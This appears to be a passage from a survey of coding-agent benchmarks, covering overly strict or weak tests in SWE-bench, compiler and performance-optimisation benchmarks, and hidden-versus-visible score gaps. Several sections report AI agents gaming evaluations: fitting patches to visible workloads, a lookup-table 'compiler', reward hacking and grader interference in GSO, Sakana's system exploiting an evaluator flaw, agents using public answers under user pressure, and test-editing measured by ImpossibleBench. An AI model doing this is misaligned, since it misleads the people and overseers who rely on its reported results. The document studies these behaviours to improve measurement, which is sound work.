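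Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task asks for a new method of passing database passwords to an external program, and that method accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first, and SWE-ABS tests this with a password given as a number. That test rejects 25 patches. They are wrong only if a Django user may reasonably write a password as a number, and the request did not mention this case.

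The original benchmark has the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described many SWE-bench tests as overly specific. The 93 developers who vetted the tasks were supposed to remove the worst ones. OpenAI's engineers later audited 138 of the 500 remaining tasks, choosing ones that its models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the agent had no way of knowing that name. The tests for a SymPy task cover three bugs, although the task describes only one.

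Models often failed the 138 audited tasks, so the 59.4% rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which means the audit found flaws in at least 16% of the full 500. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of the audit's findings and partly because models had seen some of the tasks in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (2026) then reported a similar audit of that benchmark, which judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken.

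Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, reversed the usual re-grading by loosening overly strict tests and counting how many failed patches then passed. To find such tests, two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task was flagged only if both models judged that some would fail. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence had shown whether the tests were too strict, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the rest.

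Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the flagged tasks' tests. A loosened test counted as valid only if it still failed on the unfixed code and still passed with the reference fix and with every patch that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour, 61% passed the loosened tests.

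One of the flagged tasks is to change pylint so that it stops keeping its data in its own hidden folder and follows a standard that names a folder for such data. The original test requires a different folder, meant for temporary files. None of the top 30 submissions passed that test, but all 30 passed the loosened version.

Loosening a test lets more patches pass, whether or not they are correct. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read some of them and found that, on four of the five tasks, the patches missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered. The gap between this 29% and the 61% for flagged tasks is good evidence that many of the flagged tests are too strict, but it does not show that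 all the patches that now pass are correct. For example, the loosened pylint test would accept a fix that put the data in an unsuitable temporary folder. One of the two judges was also the model that loosened the tests, so both stages could share a mistake.

Strict hidden tests may also explain why some patches were counted as overfitted. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate overfitting with a Django task about displaying JSON. One of its hidden tests requires a particular display for a value that JSON cannot store. Aggarwal and Hu flagged that task, and all 20 of the failed patches they re-graded on it passed once that requirement was removed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which asked maintainers to review passing patches, assumed instead that the benchmark never fails a patch a maintainer would merge.

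TRAE's submission, which the benchmark scored at 78.8%, appears in both SWE-ABS and the study of strict tests. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS cut the score to 62.2%, while the looser tests in the other study would raise it to 87.8%. SWE-ABS re-grades patches that passed and the other study re-grades patches that failed, so their corrections don't overlap. If both sets of corrections were entirely right, the true score would be 71.2%. The benchmark would then have misjudged about a quarter of the tasks, but its score would be only 7.6 points too high because the errors partly cancel out.

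### When correctness stays undecided

Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, asks whether the winner of a comparison depends on the patches whose correctness nobody knows. In a small example, tools A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

- On one bug, A's patch matches the developer's fix and B's fails a test.
- On another, they choose the same patch.
- On a third, B's patch fails, while A's passes every test but has not been reviewed.
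- On the last, A's patch fails, while B's passes every test but has not been reviewed.

Let a be 1 if A's unreviewed patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define b in the same way for B. A's lead in success rate is then

(1 + a − b) / 4

The lead lies somewhere between 0 and 50 percentage points. Nafis calls a comparison decided if this range excludes zero and open otherwise, so this one is open. A test that proves B's unreviewed patch wrong would raise the minimum to 25 points and decide the comparison in A's favour, but proving A's wrong instead would narrow the range to 0 to 25 points and leave the comparison open.

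Tests can only prove patches wrong, so if two tools would tie when every unreviewed patch is counted as wrong, more testing cannot separate them. Someone has to establish that a patch is correct, for example by reviewing it. Nafis ran tests for 34.7 hours of computing time without deciding one such comparison. Rerunning the developer's own fix settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some recorded failures were errors in the test system.

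Such errors can favour one model over another. Models sometimes reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and in the cases Nafis selected, such a copy must pass. Yet in one archive of patches, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's on the same bugs.

Many comparisons can still be settled despite the missing labels. In the same archive, the existing labels were enough to settle 12 of 16 comparisons between one method of choosing patches and its rivals, and further evidence settled the other four. Counting every unreviewed patch as wrong, as is common, would have produced a winner in all 16 without that further evidence.

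The top entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard are harder to rank. TRAE leads live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro by 78.8% to 77.4% on the original tests and by 87.8% to 86.0% on the looser ones, but trails it by 62.2% to 65.4% on the stronger ones. By Nafis's standard, the comparison is unresolved.

Human review can establish that a patch is correct, but reviewers disagree. In one study that Wu and colleagues audited, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. None of the developers maintained the projects, so they too had to infer what the software was meant to do.

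### How far the results apply to newer models

The oldest of these results describe models that few people still use. UTBoost and PatchDiff examined agents from 2024, and the experiment on model-written tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SWE-ABS re-graded many models that had worked in the same simple scaffold, so its results give a view of the trend. The last column below is calculated from the two scores.

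| Model | Original score | Score on stronger tests | Share of accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 58.4% | 43.8% | 25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (November 2025) | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning (December 2025) | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% |

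Over about a year, the original score tripled, while the share of accepted patches that the stronger tests rejected fell only from 28% to 21%. The comparison is rough because stronger models also solve harder tasks, where errors may be more likely. Some of the rejected patches may also be correct, which would hide part of any improvement. The newest patches in these experiments date from February 2026, so the results don't cover the stronger models released since then.

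## Experiments on code written to run faster

A patch meant to speed up a program may break it, keep its answers right but leave its running time unchanged apart from measurement noise, or make it faster. The speedup may also be a narrow optimisation, like the table of 31 stored leap years. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to both test and time the code on inputs that the agent did not see.

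Compilers suit such experiments well. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and improves the code on the way. One method, peephole optimisation, replaces a few neighbouring instructions with faster ones that have the same effect, such as replacing a multiplication by 8 with a shift of three binary places. LLVM, an open-source framework on which many compilers are built, keeps a large collection of rules for these replacements in a component called InstCombine. When developers notice code that InstCombine fails to improve, they file an issue, typically with one short program and the better version they expected.

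*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces PeepholeBench, a benchmark built from issues that report missed compiler optimisations. An issue usually gives one example, but a good fix covers every program to which the same reasoning applies. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent generalises from the reported case.

### From one example to a general rule

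LLVM pull request 157030 began with an issue about a calculation that shifts 4 (100 in binary) right by x bits and keeps only the lowest bit.

| x | 4 shifted right by x | Lowest bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler can drop the shift and test whether x == 2.

Shifting the constant right by x moves the bit at position x, counting from zero on the right, into the lowest place, so the calculation gives bit x of the constant. A power of two, 2^k, has a single 1 at position k, so the answer is x == k. A low-bit mask, 2^n − 1, has ones at positions 0 to n − 1, so the answer is x < n. For example, 15 is 1111 in binary, so the answer is x < 4.

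Processors also have two kinds of right shift. A logical shift fills the empty places on the left with zeros, while an arithmetic shift fills them with copies of the leftmost bit, which keeps negative numbers negative. Both rules are right for both kinds of shift, because LLVM does not define a shift by as many places as the number has bits, so the filled-in bits never reach the lowest place.

The human fix applies the rule for powers of two and the rule for masks to both kinds of shift. A fix by OpenAI's Codex CLI applies only the rule for powers of two, and only to logical shifts. It would turn a logical shift of 16 into the test x == 4, but it leaves the calculation with 15 unchanged. Every program it produces in these cases is correct, and the reported example is faster. The fix is still a narrow optimisation, because it covers only one of the four combinations of rule and shift that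 the same reasoning supports.

A new rule can also prevent an older one from being applied, because InstCombine tries its rules in a fixed order and applies the first that matches. In one variant of the calculation, the constant is −128 and the code carries extra guarantees that let an existing rule simplify the result to 1. The human contributor put the new rule after that one, but an agent put its rule earlier, so the compiler produced a comparison where it used to produce a constant.

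The human fix is also flawed. Replacing the calculation saves time only if the compiler can then remove the shift. If another part of the program still needs the shifted value, the shift has to stay, and the compiler has only replaced a fast operation with a slower comparison. The human rule makes the replacement even in that case. A reference fix is therefore an imperfect standard for speed, as it was for correctness in the bug-fix experiments.

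### How PeepholeBench grades a patch

The benchmark consists of 19 merged pull requests, which resolved 21 issues. All date from after 1 September 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. The researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, three times each on every task. The agents received the old codebase, the issue and parts of LLVM's contributor guide. The prompt included an instruction to generalise the optimisation, so a vague request cannot explain a narrow patch.

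The pull requests came with 270 test programs. The researchers altered these to make 18,673 more, for instance by swapping an operator, changing a constant to a boundary value or adding a second use of an intermediate result. They then compiled each program with the patched compiler and examined the output with two tools.

Alive2 checks correctness by translating the program before and after optimisation into logical formulas and searching for an input on which the new version does something the old one did not allow. If no such input exists, it has proved the change correct for every input, which no finite set of tests could do. However, the proof covers only that program. The agent's rule will be applied to many others, of which the 18,673 altered programs are only a sample.

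The other tool, llvm-mca, estimates how many processor cycles and elementary operations the code needs. Xu and colleagues call a change profitable if it lowers at least one of these estimates and raises neither. They call it valid if Alive2 proves it correct and the resulting code is no slower than the program before optimisation.

| Patches by | Valid | Profitable | Profitable where the human fix was not |
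|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 98.4% | 16.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

The validity figures favour cautious patches. This comparison includes only programs that the unpatched compiler already handled validly, so a patch that did nothing would score 100% for validity and zero for profit. Three of the four models came close to humans on validity but improved little more than half as many programs. Many of the altered programs offer nothing to improve, so the human profit score of 16.4% is useful only for comparison with the other rows, not as a success rate.

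Averages over thousands of programs also hide the failures that matter most in a compiler, where one bad rule can damage any program that triggers it. Under a stricter standard, where a run succeeds only if every altered program is valid, the success rate was 68% for Sonnet 4.6, 63% for GPT-5.4, 54% for GPT-5.4 mini and 47% for Gemini 3 Flash. If the code must also never be slower than with the human fix, the rates drop to between 19% and 28%.

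Under-generalisation, as in the Codex patch for 157030, was the most common fault. It appeared in 13 of the 19 pull requests for Sonnet 4.6 and for both GPT models, and in 9 for Gemini 3 Flash. These counts include a pull request if any of its three runs showed the fault, so they overstate how often the fault appears in a single run.

Some patches made the compiler produce wrong code on four pull requests with Gemini 3 Flash, five with GPT-5.4 and seven with GPT-5.4 mini, but on none with Sonnet 4.6 or with the human fixes. One source of such errors is a rule that ignores a marker in the code guaranteeing that two numbers have the same sign. With that guarantee, it is safe to replace an unsigned comparison with a signed one. Without it, the replacement is wrong, because −1 is less than 1 as a signed number, but the same bits read as an unsigned number are the largest possible value.

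Other patches could hang the compiler. In one task, the code adds a value `a` to a pointer and then adds 8,148. An agent's rule regrouped the sum so that `a` and 8,148 were added first, but an existing rule restored the original grouping, and the two rules repeated this endlessly. The cause was again a missing check for whether an intermediate result was used a second time.

Gemini 3 Flash therefore matched the human fixes on speed but sometimes produced wrong code, while Sonnet 4.6 avoided wrong code but left many programs unimproved. Nineteen small tasks from one component of one compiler cannot rank the models in general, but they do show that a model can write a rule that applies too rarely or too often. An ordinary test suite can miss both errors.

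### Where the agents' code was better

Agents also found improvements that the human contributors had missed. Pull request 158097 merges comparisons such as "x is less than 0.01 or x is less than 1.99" into "x is less than 1.99". Floating-point numbers include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), and a comparison can be defined to return either true or false when it meets one. The human rule covers only comparisons that return false for NaN, while several agents wrote rules that cover both kinds.

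On the same pull request, Sonnet 4.6 passed all the project's tests in all three runs but produced slower code than the human fix on some altered programs. The original tests contain no program in which another part of the code also uses the result of "x is less than 1.99". In such programs, the human rule reuses that result, whereas Sonnet's rule computes it again.

Tests also rejected better code. Pull request 161020 concerns sums of identical values, and one of its tests adds eight copies of a one-bit number. One-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2, so this sum is always 0. Agents' patches made the compiler simplify it directly to 0. With the human fix, an older rule applies first and produces instructions that count the ones, and the test passes only if the output contains exactly those instructions. Of the 12 runs on this task, seven gave valid code that was never slower than the human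 fix's, but only one passed the project's tests. Xu and colleagues submitted a change that gives the better rule priority, and LLVM has merged it.

Some human speed-ups also failed the researchers' validity check, on 288 altered programs across nine of the 19 pull requests. All but one of these failures were slowdowns, and none involved wrong code.

### Broken, unchanged or faster in whole projects

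A peephole rule may be only a few lines long, and the issue shows which instructions to replace. In a large library, an agent first has to find out why the program is slow, and a model that is good at fixing bugs may not be good at this. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) timed correct bug fixes from four models. Claude had resolved the most issues, but its code ranked behind GPT's and DeepSeek's for speed.

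Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) separate the three possible outcomes most clearly in *SWE-Opt*. They collected 102 human optimisations from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, three Python libraries for working with data. The agent is told which function to improve but is not shown the human fix or the programs that will time its patch. The researchers time each patch on inputs of different sizes and kinds, typically six combinations per task. They repeat the measurements until the average is stable and accept a difference only if it is at least twice the noise.

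The table is calculated from their published rates for agents that could explore the codebase and revise their work for up to 50 steps.

| Model | Did not apply or failed tests | No detectable change in speed | Detectable change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.7% | 70.6% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 69.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5.9% | 76.5% | 17.6% |

The human fixes brought a detectable gain on 93.1% of the same tasks, so the measurements were sensitive enough to find one. The last column is an upper limit on real gains because it can include slowdowns. Most of the agents' patches were harmless but did not make the code faster. A project that merged them would have more code to maintain for no benefit, and its test suite would not reveal this.

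Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that letting a model explore and revise improves correctness but not speed, though their figures show some improvement in both. When GPT-5.2 was given the files that the human had edited and had to write each patch in one go, only 3.9% of its patches changed the speed detectably, and on average they made the code slower. When it worked as an agent, the share rose to 14.7% and the average speedup was 1.18 times, still far short of the human result.

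The average gain is misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detectable changes averaged a factor of 25.29, compared with 15.48 for the human fixes, but a few extreme cases produced most of that average, which also excludes the 85% of tasks with no detectable change. In one task, which computes statistics over a sliding window of data, a patch that Sonnet wrote in one attempt gave a speedup that grew with input size, reaching about 100 times. A benchmark with only small inputs would have missed most of this gain, and one with only large inputs can miss a slowdown on small inputs.

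Correct patches that bring no speedup are also common on other benchmarks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) planted 65 known causes of slowness in systems made of many cooperating services. The best agent scored 42.0 out of 100, and many of the failed patches kept the system working without making it measurably faster.

PerfBench consists of 81 performance bugs from projects on Microsoft's .NET platform. The agent OpenHands fixed 3% of them, according to *JETO-Bench* (2026), and 20% when it had to benchmark its own fix, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026). An agent that never times its code cannot tell whether a change made it faster, so requiring benchmarks is a simple remedy for part of the problem, though most of the bugs remained unfixed. *Merged, Not Measured* also found that some of the performance fixes merged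 by real projects bring no significant gain.

### Patches fitted to the workload the agent can see

Unlike SWE-Opt, which hides its timing programs, *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the same workload that will be used to time its patch. Each of its 498 tasks, drawn from nine Python libraries, is based on a human optimisation, and the library's own tests check that nothing has broken. The agents did much better under these conditions. The table shows five of the 15 models tested.

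| Model | Failed tests | Slower than before | Faster than before, slower than the human fix | Faster than the human fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 18% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |

Newer models broke far less, and about half of GPT-5.2's patches ran faster than the human fix on the task's workload. But the benchmark has only one workload per task, so it doesn't test whether a speedup extends to other inputs. When Ma and colleagues read the patches, they found many that depended on properties of that workload, such as the shape of an array or the type of its elements. In an extreme case, a patch made an operation return a table unchanged when it should have transformed it, which was enough for the timing workload but broke other uses.

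One pandas task is a milder and more typical case. Comparing columns of data was slow because pandas converted the results into general-purpose Python objects. The human fix avoided the conversion altogether and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that avoided it only when the data had no missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times faster. The shortcut is correct, but it gives little or no speedup on data with missing values.

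Models also tended to stop at the first measurable gain. When they fell short of the human fix, they had typically used only 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed. Functions that the models never edited accounted for more than two-thirds of the running time that the human fixes saved.

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed the *GSO* benchmark to catch narrow patches. It has 102 tasks from 10 codebases, and many of them require changes in C or other low-level languages. The agent sees one performance test, but its patch is judged on a larger set with varied inputs. The patch succeeds if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the human speed-up. The prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, includes an instruction not to over-optimise for the specific inputs in the test the agent sees.

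The way GSO combines several timings matters here. Suppose a patch makes one input 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower. The speed-ups are 1,000 and 0.1, and their geometric mean, a common way to average ratios, is

√(1,000 × 0.1) = 10

By that measure the patch is a tenfold improvement. GSO uses the harmonic mean:

2 / (1/1,000 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.2

This counts the patch as five times slower. A user who runs both inputs equally often would see the same slowdown if each took the same time before the patch. A large gain on one input therefore cannot hide a loss on another.

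The hidden inputs exposed narrow patches. In one NumPy task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a fast version of a text-alignment function that worked only when its input arrays had matching shapes, and the patch failed. Agents also sometimes did better than the human. In another task, o4-mini rewrote a routine for reading image files so that it read only the metadata it needed instead of decompressing whole frames. The running time then grew linearly with file size rather than quadratically, while the human fix had added only a simple check.

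In May 2025, every model solved fewer than 5% of the GSO tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* now lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. Part of any such score may come from patches that game the measurement. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) used GPT-5 to compare patches with the human fix and the tests, and took the majority of several verdicts. This method classified 30% of attempts on average as gaming the task, and 18% of all attempts as doing so while passing the correctness tests. Their broad definition of gaming includes both fitting a patch to the test inputs and interfering with the grader. Many of these patches fail GSO's requirement to match 95% of the human speed-up, and the leaderboard now publishes a score adjusted for gaming beside the unadjusted one.

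GPT-5.2 was tested on all three benchmarks. It made the code faster in 86% of the SWE-fficiency tasks, where it could time the exact workload, and beat the human fix in 52%. On GSO, where the inputs were hidden, it reached the human standard in 27% of tasks. On SWE-Opt, it detectably changed the speed in at most 15%. Narrow optimisation would produce this pattern, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. GSO's human fixes are on average about twice as long as SWE-fficiency's, and SWE-Opt allows fewer steps and applies a stricter test for noise. Timing the existing SWE-fficiency patches on new inputs would show how much of the difference comes from overfitting.

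### What a speed score measures

SWE-fficiency's headline result seems to contradict its own table. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model in the original experiment, scored 0.225, which would suggest it achieved less than a quarter of the human speed-up, yet 43% of its patches were faster than the human fix. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists a newer score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3.

The explanation is again the harmonic mean, this time taken across tasks. Each task's score is the agent's speed-up divided by the human's, with a minimum of 0.001. Suppose an agent equals the human on 99 tasks and fails on one where the human made the code 1,000 times faster. Its score is

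100 / (99 × 1 + 1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.09

A single failure has cut the score from 1 to 0.09. The harmonic mean suited GSO because a user may need every input to run fast, but it suits an average over unrelated tasks less well because no single user needs all of them to run fast.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, measured this effect on real submissions. The ten worst of the 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a model's score. When they limited how much one task could lower the score, Claude 4.5 Opus rose from 0.225 to 0.904 but fell from first place to third. The median patch from Claude Opus 4.6, which then came first, was almost exactly as fast as the human fix. The low original scores therefore reflect a few severe failures more than a general shortfall. Someone who plans to merge patches without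 review might still prefer the original score.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the human speed-ups could serve as a standard. They reran the reference fixes for 740 tasks three times on each of four types of cloud machine, and applied each benchmark's own rule for what counts as a gain.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human fix faster in every rerun | Human fix met the benchmark's rule in every rerun |
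|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf fares worst of the benchmarks. It times code with the projects' ordinary unit tests, which often barely exercise the code that the human had improved. The median human fix in SWE-Perf changed the running time by 0.03%, so the "expert" standard is mostly indistinguishable from no change, and comparing an agent with it means little. GSO's figures are less damaging than they look, because its rule requires a speed-up of about 1.2 times on every selected test and machine. The median fix in GSO cut the running time by more than half.

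Chen and colleagues compared ten public submissions with the human fix on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that survived these checks. On 384 tasks, at least one submission matched the human fix. This count is generous because it picks the best of ten attempts after the fact, and for SWE-fficiency it is still based on a single visible workload. Of the 660 attempts on the other 66 tasks, 163 broke something or did not finish, 46 were correct but no faster, and 451 achieved real speedups smaller than the human's. Often the agent had chosen the same kind of optimisation as the human but had not carried it as far.

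### Generated GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on thousands of a graphics processor's units. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in AI systems, so modest speed-ups save a lot of money, and several groups have used language models to write them. KernelBench, an early benchmark with 250 tasks, checks a generated kernel's output against a reference program's on random inputs, then times the kernel. Its early version fixed the input size for each task and accepted small numerical differences. Both choices allow kernels to pass that are fast only because they do less computation.

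When a benchmark tests kernels only on fixed input sizes, a kernel can pass even if it fails at other sizes. For example, a kernel might process a matrix in blocks of 32 columns and have no code for a remainder. It passes a test with 1,024 columns, which divide into exactly 32 blocks. With 1,000 columns, it completes 31 blocks and never computes the last 8 columns. Leaving out the code for remainders makes the kernel simpler and may make it slightly faster, in which case selecting for speed favours the version that fails at other sizes.

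Numerical tolerance is harder to avoid, because a correct kernel rarely reproduces the reference exactly. Computers round after each operation, and a parallel program adds numbers in a different order from a sequential one. The checker therefore has to accept some difference, but the tolerance is only useful if it is small relative to the right answers. If a checker accepts errors of up to 0.01, and all the right answers for a task lie between −0.005 and 0.005, a kernel that skips the calculation and returns zeros will pass.

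The best-known failure came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of agents that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, outside programmers tried the published kernels and found that some of the most impressive did not do the required work and that one was slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation program, and promised to correct the paper. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the system kept whatever code scored well.

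Later in 2025, Sakana AI's researchers released robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions and was designed to close such loopholes. A very large claimed speed-up is itself a reason for suspicion. A kernel can be 100 times faster than a badly written reference, but standard operations such as matrix multiplication already run close to the limits of the hardware, so a 100-fold gain on them more likely means that part of the calculation is missing.

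## Experiments that compare the score an agent sees with a hidden one

A direct way to measure overfitting is to let an agent improve its code against a visible score, then score the final code on tests the agent never saw. A gap between the two scores can come from overfitting or from harder hidden tests. A small gap can be misleading if both sets of tests omit the same requirement, because neither score will show whether the code meets it.

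### Programs built from a specification

In SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, agents write 30 complete programs. Human-written reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. A written specification describes everything each program must do and states that users will combine its features. Agents can see a test suite that checks features one at a time, with 59 tests on average, while most tests in the hidden suite, which averages 93, check features in combination. The reference program passes both suites.

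The researchers made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several cheaper models. Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 points between the two scores.

The worst gaps grew with the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, meaning that the code passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Test coverage may account for part of this trend, because the long programs were on average nine times the length of the short ones but had almost the same number of visible tests (54 against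 53).

Zhao and colleagues also varied the search strategy, the outer program that decides which version of the code the agent revises next. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also works in sequence but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE, which three of SpecBench's four authors helped to develop, branches from the best version so far. No strategy was reliably safer than the others. With AIDE, Codex got its best hidden score but OpenCode had its largest gap, and Claude Code's gap hardly changed. Longer searches did not close the gap either.

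In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced the "compiler" that looks up stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the second program over the better one because it selects by visible score.

Showing the agent tests that combine features helped on only some tasks. It cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, widened it by 25 points on the C compiler, and made little difference on several others. Wang and colleagues likewise found that when agents had to build other agents, hidden scores stayed low even with extra visible cases.

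Human supervision did not remove the gap between visible and hidden scores. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under supervision, with a suite of more than 900 C programs as its development target. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two, whereas the suite it was built against checks only valid programs. The 83.3% also overstates how well the compiler handles unfamiliar tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest.

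### The gap in current models

The models in SpecBench date from early 2026 or before. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. On the 21 tasks where the visible cases could be scored, the researchers scored visible and hidden cases by the same rule.

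Hidden scores were on average 18 points lower than visible scores. In the main comparison of eleven models, the gap was between 10 and 22 points for all but Gemini 4 Argon, which had a gap of 35. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average. The visible score was still informative, since choosing the attempt with the best visible score gave about half the improvement that choosing by the hidden score would have given.

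Deliberate cheating explains almost none of this gap, since penalising it changed the score of only eight of the 2,912 attempts. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty, because some tasks were designed with hidden conditions unlike the visible ones.

Hidden data can also resemble the visible data too closely. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents improved a program that makes predictions about flights, and both the visible and the hidden data came from 2006. The researchers then retrained all 464 resulting programs in the same way and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The gain over the starting code was only about a third of the gain on the hidden 2006 data, although the starting code itself did slightly better on the 2007 flights. The researchers did not test why the gain shrank.

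### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents respond to a user who watches only the public score and keeps demanding improvement. Their AgentPressureBench has 34 machine-learning tasks from the competition site Kaggle. In each task, the agent writes a program that learns from training data and predicts answers for new cases. The agent's workspace also contains the correct answers for a public evaluation set, while a private set stays hidden. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one.

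The researchers ran 13 models three times on each task and counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut in any round. Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) were exploitative. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for each model family are consistent with 403. Exploitation occurred on every task and with 12 of the 13 models. The rate was 61% for GPT models, 27% for Claude models and 97% for GPT-5.4 alone. GPT-5.4 also judged whether agents had exploited the answers, but it agreed with the human majority on 92% of a sample, and most of its errors were failures to detect exploitation.

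These rates come from runs with demanding default messages, including "This still is not enough!!!", and default instructions that did not explicitly forbid using the public answers. Chen and colleagues varied the messages and the instructions on three tasks with four of the models that exploited most, for 12 runs per setting.

| Pressure from the user | Runs that exploited by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
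|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 19.67 |
| Medium | 58% | 8.17 |
| High (default) | 75% | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 42% | 12.17 |

Exploitation began earlier under stronger pressure, and performance on the private set was best under low pressure. The partial reversal under abuse is based on five runs against nine, so it may be due to chance.

Instructions had a larger effect. All 12 runs were exploitative under the default prompt. A reminder that the public answers belonged to a held-out test reduced the number to nine, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. Even with so few runs, a fall from 12 to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

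The size of the gap between public and private scores is a poor indicator of whether an agent cheated. On a task about Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the public answers and scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on a task about old Japanese handwriting and scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private. The first gap is small because the program was good at the task anyway.

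### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates shortcuts from honest mistakes by using tasks that a correct program must fail. The researchers had a model alter the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, the instructions might give the full leap-year rule while a test passes only if the program wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. The agents could see and edit the tests, but the instructions told them to follow the specification over the tests and leave the tests unchanged. Any pass therefore means that the agent violated the instructions, so the ideal score is 0%.

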